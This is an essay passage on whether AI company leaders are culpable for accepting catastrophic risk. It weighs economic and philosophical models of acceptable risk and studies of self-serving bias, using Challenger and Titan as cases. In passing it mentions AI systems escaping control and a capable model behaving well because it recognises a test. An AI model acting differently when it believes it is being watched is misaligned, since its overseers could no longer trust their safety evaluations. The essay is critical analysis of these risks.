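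The Berlin case gives that fear some support, because courts and scholars disagreed for years about what H had accepted, even though they agreed on almost everything that had happened. Davaanyam and colleagues prefer the American definition in this respect, since it doesn't require a court to establish the offender's attitude to the risk at all. The evidence about the director would at least be better than the evidence about a man who crossed a junction in a second or two, because her company's schedules, budgets and internal messages would show what she did each time somebody raised the danger.

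Even if the jury knew everything about her, they would still have to decide how much concern the people at risk were owed, because Duff's test requires an *unreasonable* lack of concern. If she sincerely gave no weight to future generations, jurors would have to reject her theory of value before they could call her indifferent to the loss of those generations, just as they would before counting that loss against her on the standard account.

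## The arguments for running a catastrophic risk from AI

The director is hypothetical, but the heads of several real AI companies have acknowledged a danger like hers and continued to build AI. The skier Nathan Hall could justify his risk only by his enjoyment of a fast run, but AI developers can cite the prospect of longer lives, greater wealth and protection from less careful competitors. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much risk such benefits could justify.

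### What the leaders have said

In May 2023, AI scientists and executives published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024), more than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

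Amodei gave his estimate of a 10–25% chance of disaster in an interview the same year. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, has collected other statements. In September 2023 Elon Musk, the head of xAI, told American senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero". In 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20%. These figures are hard to compare because AI could go badly wrong without killing everyone.

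Altman's tone has changed. In 2015 he said that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and asked Congress to license AI developers. In 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership, and wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". But in November 2025 OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and said that nobody should deploy them without being able to "robustly align and control" them, which means making them pursue the goals people intend and keeping the ability to correct them.

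In 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* describes its chapters on misuse, concentration of power, lost jobs, AI systems that escape control, and dangers nobody has thought of. Amodei still insists that developers must press on, and ends the essay with "We have no time to lose."

Some people in the industry deny that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of extinction "complete B.S." in 2024. If he was sincere, he does not need to argue that the benefits outweigh the risk, but Amodei, Musk and Altman do.

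### Why they go ahead

The most attractive argument for running the risk is that AI could speed up medicine. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. About 62 million people die each year, mostly from disease and ageing. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million preventable deaths. A cautious regulator may overlook these deaths because it never sees the people affected.

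Another argument is that careful people should be the ones who build the most advanced systems. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence to benefit humanity, that OpenAI's founders partly distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. The best argument for this strategy is that a company in the lead has time to stop and check its system, while a company that has fallen behind has no leading system to delay. But each new company added a competitor to the race, which made it harder for any of them to stop.

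Leaders also say that somebody will build the technology whatever they do. Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". A more careful version of the argument is that governments could try to stop AI, but the attempt would make matters worse. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ways this could happen. Research might move to less scrupulous countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that progress would be explosive when the pause ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a dangerous amount of state power.

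Häggström replies that explaining why someone joined a race does not excuse joining it. He also doubts that Chinese leaders want to destroy the world any more than American leaders do, so an agreement may be possible. Whether competition makes it necessary to go ahead depends largely on facts about the rivals, as it did for the director.

The argument from inevitability also weakens the argument from medicine. If rivals will build the technology anyway, they will also deliver the cures, and the company can take credit only for making them arrive sooner or more safely. If the cures depend on the company, the danger does too. A leader can make both arguments only by claiming a smaller benefit than "we will cure cancer".

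### How much risk growth could justify

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. He measures how good a year of life is with a standard formula, in which *c* is a person's consumption and today's American average counts as 1:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1

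Death counts as zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. The number γ (gamma) measures risk aversion, and the higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses value. To set ū, Jones uses a typical American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

If γ is 2, the formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. A year of life today scores 6, and no amount of wealth can raise the score above 7, so people who gamble everything for unlimited wealth risk losing 6 to gain at most 1. If γ is 1, the formula becomes 6 + log c, which has no upper limit, so enough growth can make up for a very large risk.

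Jones then compares a future without AI, in which consumption grows by 2% a year, with one in which AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a one-time risk at the start that everyone dies. In both, 1% of people die each year from ordinary causes, and Jones discounts the future by another 1% a year. If γ is 2, total welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without AI, and 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7 with it if nothing goes wrong. The gamble is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%, which is slightly less than the director's 5%.

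The table shows how the highest acceptable risk changes with γ and with the benefits AI delivers. In the last column, AI also halves the ordinary death rate, which raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

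When risk aversion (γ) is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value as an extra car does. Given the leaders' own risk estimates, their case therefore depends on medicine. If Amodei's 10–25% estimate referred to extinction, growth alone could not justify the risk at these levels of risk aversion, but halving the death rate could. Curing cancer would not halve the death rate, since most people die of other causes.

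The results also depend on differences in risk that nobody knows how to measure. In a simpler version of the model, society decides how many years to run an AI that adds 10% to consumption each year. If γ is 1 and the annual risk of extinction is 1%, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting about a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If the annual risk is 2%, society should never switch it on. Another year is worth the risk only while the growth rate divided by the annual risk exceeds the value of a year of life, which starts at 6. That ratio is 10 when the risk is 1% and 5 when it is 2%.

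Risk aversion also varies from person to person. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth than rich people and could reasonably accept more risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion may decide whether to deploy such a system. A leader who uses a γ of 1 because it matches her own temperament is choosing for billions of people who may be more cautious. American courts refuse to let a defendant's temperament lower the standard for recklessness, and by the same reasoning she would not be allowed to choose γ to suit herself.

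### Longer lives for people already alive

Bostrom makes a bolder case for accepting risk. He objects to comparisons between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a player who puts down the revolver is safe. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Everyone alive today will die without a medical breakthrough, and he thinks superintelligence might provide one.

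His calculation counts only people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate people would live for about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If the system added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

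Waiting might make the system safer, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Suppose the risk starts at 5% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A year's delay would cut the risk by only half a percentage point, while about 2.5% of the population would die during that year. In this model it is better to launch at once. If research instead halves the risk each year, the best delay is about seven months. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is more than nine years.

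Bostrom also considers people who value their later years less, or who dislike gambling with their lives. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. These assumptions usually lengthen the best delay, but seldom by decades unless the risk is high and safety research is slow. Giving priority to the worst off shortens the delay, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

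He concludes that developers should often move quickly until they can build such a system, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because they can learn most about its safety once it exists to study. The leading company could pause alone until a competitor caught up. He thinks such a pause is less likely to backfire than a government ban, but warns that any lead today is only a few months. His conclusion fits OpenAI's statement of November 2025, which made control a condition of deployment, not of research. The weakness of both is that a system can be dangerous before its release, while staff are still testing it.

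Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach, though he thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view. A company leader who cites the 97% figure as permission to take the risk therefore claims more than Bostrom does.

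The surgery comparison also hides a moral difference. Bostrom's basic model scores a 5% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 5% of the population, as long as the survivors enjoy the same long lives. Jones also treats these as equivalent, though he notes that many people would not. Hardly anyone would let a company kill 400 million people so that the rest could live longer. A defender could answer that the gamble is fairer, because everybody faces the same odds and stands to gain. That is a good reply to the worry about unequal treatment, but it doesn't address the fact that the patient in Bostrom's comparison consents to the risk and the public has not.

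### Two per cent, thirty-five times

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. It considers a bargain in which humanity risks existential catastrophe to learn the answers to all its greatest questions, such as what came before the Big Bang. Aaronson called the highest chance of catastrophe that someone would accept their "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

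Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the actual danger. A person could think the risk is 20% and accept only 2%, in which case she should want to stop. Aaronson gave his estimate two weeks later in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. He put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured going on "with extreme caution". He later joked in *On being wrong about AI* that he had found his 2% by averaging the views of his most worried friends, around 50%, with those of everyone else he knew, around 0.1%.

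By 2025 he had become more worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about a draft of the book of that name, he called on governments to be more cautious and wished he had reached this view sooner, though his earlier position had been sincere and carefully considered.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, begins his reply with a taxi driver who is stuck at an opening drawbridge and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Releasing a powerful AI model offers far greater benefits, but it puts eight billion lives at risk, nobody knows the odds, and, unlike the driver, its developers haven't asked the people they would endanger.

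Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to worry about, but does not say where he would draw the line. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He believes the present danger is well above 10%. Others may disagree, but he argues that developers must show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system, and that their tests can't show this. Testers can try only a fraction of the situations a model will meet, and a capable model might behave well because it has recognised the test.

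His rule matters because nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger. If critics had to prove that the danger was large, developers could always go ahead when nobody knew its size. Bostrom would answer that delay kills people too, so people who favour caution must also justify their position. But a society that delays too long can change its mind, whereas extinction is permanent. The rule suits regulators and moral critics better than criminal courts, where the prosecution would have to prove that the risk was unjustified.

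Häggström also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's separately to each new model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one release, it seems acceptable for the next one too, and for every competitor's. Over 35 such releases, the chance of catastrophe would be about 51% (1 − 0.98³⁵). To keep the total at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. Three releases at 2% would already exceed the 4.9% total risk that growth alone justified in Jones's model when γ was 2.

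The sum assumes that each release adds an independent risk. If the danger comes almost entirely from the first superintelligent system, earlier releases add little risk, and a safe superintelligence might protect people from later ones. But a developer who makes this argument can no longer cite earlier harmless releases as evidence that the first superintelligent system will be safe.

### Asking the people at risk

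In his 2025 paper, Häggström asks for democratic consent from voters who understand the issue and have had a chance to decide it at an election. He does not require everyone to agree, since an individual veto would stop almost any large project. In *Full speed ahead!* he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent at all. He suspects that most people would think it was mad to offer them a thousand-year life in return for a serious chance of dying in 2030.

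Aaronson answered in 2023 that nobody had asked the public before introducing the printing press, electricity or cars. He also recalled that campaigners against nuclear power were sure they were protecting the world but, in his view, increased its dependence on fossil fuels. A ban on advanced AI would likewise bind people who had never agreed to it, including patients whose lives the technology might have saved.

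These are good reasons to take the downsides of caution into account. They are weaker reasons for acting without permission, because earlier inventors did not think they had a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation. The calculations also make the lack of consent harder to excuse. If going ahead is clearly in everyone's interest, as a defender of Bostrom's figures might say, developers should be able to persuade a majority. If they can't, either the public has misunderstood its own interests or the calculation leaves out something people care about, such as their grandchildren.

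### Justified, or only defensible?

The highest acceptable risk in these models ranges from about 1% to almost 100%. Jones's figure drops to 0.9% when γ is 3, AI brings unlimited wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, and future people count for more. If γ is exactly 1, unlimited wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. A thoughtful person could therefore believe it is right to go ahead, but the arguments don't show that this belief is correct.

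Much of the disagreement is about whether only existing people matter. The director's slower programme would deliver the same cures ten years later and cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 0.5%. On Bostrom's assumptions, going ahead now gives each living person an average of 1,330 more years (0.95 × 1,400), while waiting gives them only about 1,090, because 22% of them would die during the ten years. So if only existing people matter, the director should not wait.

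Counting future people equally reverses the answer. Häggström cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth, which is more than a million for each person alive today. Going ahead now would bring the cures forward by ten years but add 4.5 percentage points to the chance that none of those future people exists. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that on this view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

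The comparison also depends on what AI can do. If the system would make people richer but not extend their lives much, Jones's figures give little support for accepting a 5% risk unless γ is close to 1. If safer and more specialised AI could find most of the same cures, only the remaining cures would count as a benefit of the dangerous system. Research could in principle settle both points, but not whether unborn people count, or whether a company may risk people's lives for their own good without asking them.

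The distinction between a justified risk and a defensible one could matter in an American court. A director who had worked through these arguments honestly might persuade jurors that her mistake was not gross enough to make her reckless. This would be harder if she had set γ at 1, left out future generations and assumed that only her system could find the cures, because each of those choices favours the decision she wanted to make.

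## Self-serving optimism and responsibility for one's beliefs

A director who chooses every assumption that favours her project may not notice she is doing it. She may set out to make an honest estimate, arrive at a convenient one and believe it completely. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people steer their thinking towards a conclusion they want, often without realising it. If the director reached her 5% in this way, she isn't lying about it, but she may still be to blame for believing it.

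### Clifford's shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs. People have suggested that it may not be seaworthy, and he wonders whether to pay for an overhaul. Then he reminds himself that it has survived many storms, decides to trust in Providence, and stops suspecting the builders of dishonesty. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

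Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the emigrants' deaths. He accepts that the man sincerely believed the ship was sound, but says this "can in no wise help him", because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had. He had acquired it by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because his guilt depends on how he came by the belief, not on whether it was true.

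Someone might object that the owner's fault was in what he did, not in what he believed, because he could have had the ship examined however sure he felt. Clifford agrees that strong conviction doesn't remove the duty to investigate, but adds that a person who already holds a belief, or wants to hold it, cannot investigate as fairly as someone in doubt. An inspection the owner ran himself after convincing himself the ship was safe would have been less reliable than one he ordered while he was still worried.

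Suppose that, unlike Clifford's shipowner, a second owner pays an honest surveyor, who misses the rot. The second owner is just as sincere and just as wrong as the first, but few people would blame him. So Clifford seems right that how an owner forms his belief can determine whether he is guilty. Now suppose that a third owner thinks about the doubts for an evening and, because he badly wants the ship to be sound, honestly finds them weak. He is much harder to judge. Clifford blames his own shipowner for having "knowingly and willingly worked himself into that frame of mind", but the third owner hasn't knowingly suppressed anything.

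Whether criminal law would treat Clifford's shipowner as reckless could depend on which moment the court considers. When the ship sails, he is no longer aware of any danger, so on the standard account he is negligent at worst. But he was aware of it when he decided against the overhaul, and English judges have been willing to call someone reckless if he recognized a risk and then drove it out of his mind.

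The director has not dismissed the danger, since she still puts it at 5%. Clifford also accepts that people must often act on probabilities when they lack the evidence for a firm belief, so he would not condemn her merely for going ahead under uncertainty. His argument applies to how she arrived at 5% when the evidence on her desk supported 20%.

### How a role changes an estimate

Experiments suggest that many people are like the third shipowner. In a series of studies by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and others, pairs of people played the two sides of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both players read the same 27 pages of material and guessed how much a real judge had awarded after reading the same pages. According to Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost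 twice as high as the defendants'. The players earned a bonus for accurate guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate and probably believed what they wrote.

Whether people learn their side before or after reading the evidence seems to matter. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes a version of the experiment where some players learned their side only after they had read the file and made their guesses. The experimenters expected these pairs to settle more often, because it is easier to read a file in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review the whole series in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. The director read most of the evidence about her system after taking the job, so she is like a plaintiff who knows her side from the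 start.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for the same effect in professionals. They gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five invented cases in which a company's accounts were questionable. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for a potential investor in it. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Nobody paid them for approving, and they knew that the study was about auditors' independence and bias.

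This experiment didn't measure what the auditors privately believed. To study private beliefs, Moore and his colleagues had members of the public advise either the buyer or the seller of a company. The advisers then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned extra money if it was close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Acting for a client was enough to bias the estimates, even when advisers received a fixed fee and gained nothing from a high or low price.

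The advisers had some idea that their role had influenced them, but they badly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, when those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a follow-up, 57% of advisers bet they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were. If the director says she has allowed for her own bias, she may be sincere and still have allowed for very little of it.

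### Avoiding information and making excuses

People can also protect a convenient belief by not checking whether it is true. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang in which players chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they knew that taking $6 would leave an anonymous partner with $1 instead of $5, 74% took the $5. In another version, there was an even chance that the partner's payments were swapped, which would make $6 better for both players. Players could click a button to find out, at no cost, but 44% did not, and 86% of those took the $6.

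Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people from experiments of this kind. Two of them summarised the findings in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*. About 40% of people chose not to find out how their decision would affect the other person. When everyone knew the consequences, 55% made the generous choice, but only 39% did when they could avoid knowing.

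People who asked for the information were seven percentage points more likely to be generous than people who received it without asking. If laziness were the only reason people didn't ask, the two groups should have behaved alike. The difference suggests that generous people tend to ask, and that some of those who don't ask are avoiding a reason to be generous. Others may have been lazy or confused.

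Researchers disagree about how to interpret the avoidance. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, conclude that many people share fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann mentions the more charitable explanation that some players sincerely think fairness requires less of them when they are uncertain. On either explanation, the players who didn't click could not plead a false belief. They took $6 knowing there was an even chance that doing so would cost their partner $4.

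In an experiment on charitable giving, the bias affected how much a known risk mattered to people. *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Exley, 2016) first measured how large a donation to the American Red Cross each of 100 students valued as much as $10 for themselves. The students then compared guaranteed payments with lotteries. A 5% chance that the charity would get nothing reduced the value they put on its lottery by 8% when the alternative was also money for the charity, and by 32% when the alternative was money for themselves.

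The students were more relaxed about risk when it suited them. When they had to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity, a 50% chance of getting nothing lowered the value they placed on a lottery for the charity by 60%, but on a lottery for themselves by only 40%. When they didn't have to choose, both values fell by about 50%. Exley had told the students the exact probabilities, so they could not have been mistaken about the odds. Her experiment is therefore the closest of these studies to the director's weighing of benefits against risks. The director and her critics might agree that the risk is 5%, but her interest in going ahead could still make it look small to her.

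People can even adopt a convenient moral principle. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which pairs of students stuffed the same number of envelopes at different, arbitrary rates of pay. The better-paid student then divided the pair's earnings and kept 59% on average. Afterwards the same students divided money between two strangers who had worked at the same unequal rates. Although they now had nothing to gain, 39% of those whose choices fitted the theory still favoured the better-paid stranger. People who had not first divided money with a partner split the strangers' money equally. Some of the students had apparently persuaded themselves that higher pay meant they deserved more, though others may have sympathised with the stranger in their own position.

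Spiekermann also reports a study by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez in which one player could offer to split $10 equally, to keep $8 of it, or to let a coin toss decide between those two splits. Of the players making the offer, 81% thought the coin toss was fair, but only 51% of the receivers agreed. The players making the offer guessed that 76% of the receivers would think it fair. An executive who feels sure that the public would accept a gamble on its behalf if it understood the benefits may be making the same mistake.

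### From a game to an executive's office

These players had a few minutes to decide and a few dollars at stake, and they were not risking anyone's life. The director has months, expert advisers and a strong personal reason to avoid a catastrophe, which might make her more careful. But she also stands to gain far more than they did, she has held her role for years, and many of her colleagues share her hopes. Spiekermann points out that a biased belief is much easier to keep when everyone around you shares it. We cannot tell from the experiments whether the bias would be larger or smaller in her case.

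Experience would not necessarily correct self-serving optimism. Babcock and colleagues argue that professionals learn to correct this bias only if they become aware of it and awareness helps. A lawyer might learn from losing trials, although it would probably take many losses to convince her that the fault was hers and not the judges'. A director who underestimates the risk of extinction cannot learn this way, because no one would survive an extinction to learn from it.

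The results are also averages, which do not show that any particular person is biased. Suppose that working for the company led some auditors to approve accounts they would otherwise have rejected, and never had the opposite effect. Then of every 29 approvals, eight were due to the role and 21 would have happened anyway. Someone who knew only that an auditor who approved the accounts was working for the company should still think it more likely than not that the approval was unbiased. Likewise, a jury could not conclude that the director's estimate was biased just because she had a stake in it.

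### Three grounds for blame

If the director's estimate was biased, her critics could blame her for an earlier choice that led to it. Suppose she cancelled an independent forecast last year because she expected a frightening figure, and has gradually come to believe her own estimate. She would then be like Clifford's shipowner, who knew what he was doing when he put his doubts aside. The philosophers who trace blame for moral ignorance back to a knowing wrong could accept this as a clear case, provided she realised at the time that cancelling the forecast might leave her mistaken about a danger to other people. Choosing the wrong forecasting method by mistake would not be enough.

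The law has a related idea called wilful blindness. In the leading American case, Global-Tech Appliances v SEB (2011), the US Supreme Court held that people are wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning of it. SEB had patented a deep fryer that stayed cool on the outside. A subsidiary of Global-Tech bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied it. The subsidiary then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that its fryer was a copy, and he failed to find SEB's patent. The Court treated the company as if it had known about the infringement.

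Both conditions would be hard to prove against the director. She might have avoided a test because it was expensive, and she might never have thought it highly probable that the true risk was 20%. The Model Penal Code also protects a person who actually believes that the fact does not exist, so sincere optimism can be a complete answer to a claim of wilful blindness. But wilful blindness matters mainly for offences that require knowledge. If the charge is recklessness, the prosecution need only prove awareness of a substantial risk, and someone who avoids a test because she fears the result already suspects such a risk.

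Her critics could also treat the bias itself as a lack of concern for the people at risk. This follows from Duff's argument about careless estimates, and it would apply even if she never knowingly avoided anything. For example, Clifford's shipowner might have remembered his doubts if his own children had been on board.

The experiments weaken this argument. Moore's advisers were biased in favour of strangers who paid them a fixed fee, and it would be odd to say that they all lacked concern for the truth or for the people on the other side. A fault this common reveals little about the character of any one person who has it. The argument is stronger if the director is careful in some matters and careless in others. Suppose she asks three outside firms to check her revenue forecast but accepts the first reassuring estimate of the danger to the public. She clearly knows how to guard against wishful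 thinking, and she does so when the company's money is at stake.

If the director knows that people in her position tend to underestimate danger, she is aware of a risk that her own estimate is too low. If she then does nothing to check that estimate, she may be reckless in forming her belief.

### Challenger

At NASA, people's estimates of the space shuttle's risk varied with their jobs. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman pointed out that a risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years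 and expect to lose only one. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about one in 68.

Feynman did not decide whether the managers believed their figure or used it to reassure the people who paid for the shuttle. Even a sincere belief in it would have been a poor defence of this launch. The accident happened because a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in such low temperatures. NASA officials objected, and a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then approved the launch. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

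In a long study of the decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that engineers and managers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, found reasons each time to regard the damage as acceptable, and so slowly came to think it normal. She calls this the normalisation of deviance, and it is a different explanation from ambition corrupting the managers' judgement. On her account, people can gradually come to accept a grave danger while following their organisation's rules, without any one of them choosing to ignore it. That makes it harder to find the earlier culpable choice, though the engineers' warning on the last evening gave everyone who heard it a reason to think again.

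### Titan

Stockton Rush, the head of OceanGate, received clearer personal warnings. He took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull that no independent body had certified. In 2018 OceanGate dismissed its director of marine operations, who had reported safety problems. Rush told another critic that he was tired of hearing he would kill someone and took it as "a serious personal insult". In June 2023 the hull imploded during a dive, killing Rush and the four other people on board.

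The US Coast Guard's investigation, published in August 2025, found that OceanGate had not properly investigated a loud bang that people heard on a 2022 dive, even though readings from the company's own monitoring system changed afterwards. It also described a workplace where the threat of dismissal discouraged staff from raising safety concerns. The investigators concluded that Rush's negligence had contributed to the four other deaths, and that he might have faced criminal charges if he had survived.

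Rush very probably believed that Titan was safe enough, since he went down in it himself. AI developers likewise point out that they and their families would die in a catastrophe. This is good evidence that they are sincere but not, as Rush's death shows, that they are right. Rush's case is also closer to Clifford's story than NASA's is, because he himself received the warnings, resented them and decided what to do about them.

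### Why AI leaders go ahead

Leaders of AI companies have strong reasons to want their work to be worth the risk, including wealth, fame and the chance to shape the future. Häggström admits that speculating about people's psychology can be uncharitable, but he thinks it matters when those people are so powerful. He rules out ignorance as the reason they take the risk, because several of them have publicly acknowledged the danger. He suggests four other causes: the leaders' belief that someone else would build the technology anyway, distrust between companies, a macho culture of "we can handle it", and short-term market pressure. He compares companies that give in to market pressure to players who always look after themselves in a game that everyone would win by cooperating.

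Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe superintelligence would kill everyone, discuss the same question in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin with the cynical explanation that an engineer may think the world will probably end whether or not she works for OpenAI, so she might as well earn a large salary in the meantime. They quote Elon Musk, who said in 2025 that even if AI turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". But they don't think cynicism explains most of what AI leaders do.

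Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on habit and optimism. They say bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei's lower figure of 10% for a civilisation-scale disaster is ten thousand times as high. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have grown used to such numbers by exchanging them casually. They compare the researchers to anaesthetists, who for more than two decades seem to have accepted a patient death rate over a hundred times today's because it was low by the standards of medicine. They also compare AI leaders to a contractor on his first bridge who says there is at most a 20% chance of problems and dismisses the engineers who write to him about specific flaws.

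Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some leaders do not fully believe their own warnings. They say that in 2015, calling AI a threat to the world could attract attention and funding, and a person could do it without picturing the deaths of her own friends. They find no grief or horror in Altman's remark from that year about the end of the world. If they are right, a leader who quotes a 10% risk may not be aware of it the way a driver is aware of a pedestrian. But never having meant one's own warnings would be a strange defence to a charge of recklessness. Someone who says "this could kill everyone" and feels nothing still knows enough to stop and think about the risk, as Ferzan's opaquely reckless driver does.

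The odds that leaders and senior researchers have given do not fit a simple story of wishful thinking. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". A former head of OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence gave a range of 10% to 90%. People who had talked themselves into feeling safe would presumably give lower figures. Yudkowsky and Soares think even these figures are too low, but they base that conclusion on their own arguments about the technology, not on any measurement of bias. To measure such bias, researchers could compare people's estimates before and after they joined an AI company. Simply comparing insiders with outsiders would not be enough, because the two groups may have disagreed from the start.

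If self-serving bias affects AI leaders, it may affect their other beliefs more than their estimates of the danger. Critics can easily compare published probabilities, but it is much harder to check whether a rival would really be less careful, whether only the most dangerous kind of system could find the cures, or whether a 10% risk is worth taking. Moore's advisers had to value a company that nobody could value exactly, and Exley's students, who were given fixed odds, changed their attitude to risk in their own favour. An executive could be careful and honest in estimating the risk at 5% and still deceive herself about what that estimate justifies.

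Yudkowsky and Soares give a possible example. When people now ask engineers at AI companies why they go on, some answer that China would otherwise get there first. OpenAI's founders did not give that reason when they started, and someone who really feared both a Chinese lead and the dangers of AI would at least propose a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are guessing about motives. A reason that people find only after they have begun something may also still be a good one.

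### What can be said for the optimists

Showing that someone had a motive to believe something does not show that the belief is false. A shipowner who would lose money on an overhaul may still own a sound ship, as Clifford accepts when he imagines the ship arriving safely. The owner's motive is a reason to rely less on his word and more on an inspection of the timbers. Similarly, critics who only explain why AI leaders are optimistic have not given a reason to think the risk is high.

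Pessimists have motives too. A researcher who warns of extinction may attract donations, readers and invitations to speak, and may find it embarrassing to back down after years of warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares sell books about the danger, and their remark about funding in 2015 implies that raising alarm can bring in money. They answer that people who spoke seriously about the danger then mostly got puzzled looks. They also concede that intuitive estimates can be too high as well as too low. The financial rewards are probably much larger for optimists today, but the experiments suggest that this may not matter much, because belonging to a side biased even people who earned nothing from it.

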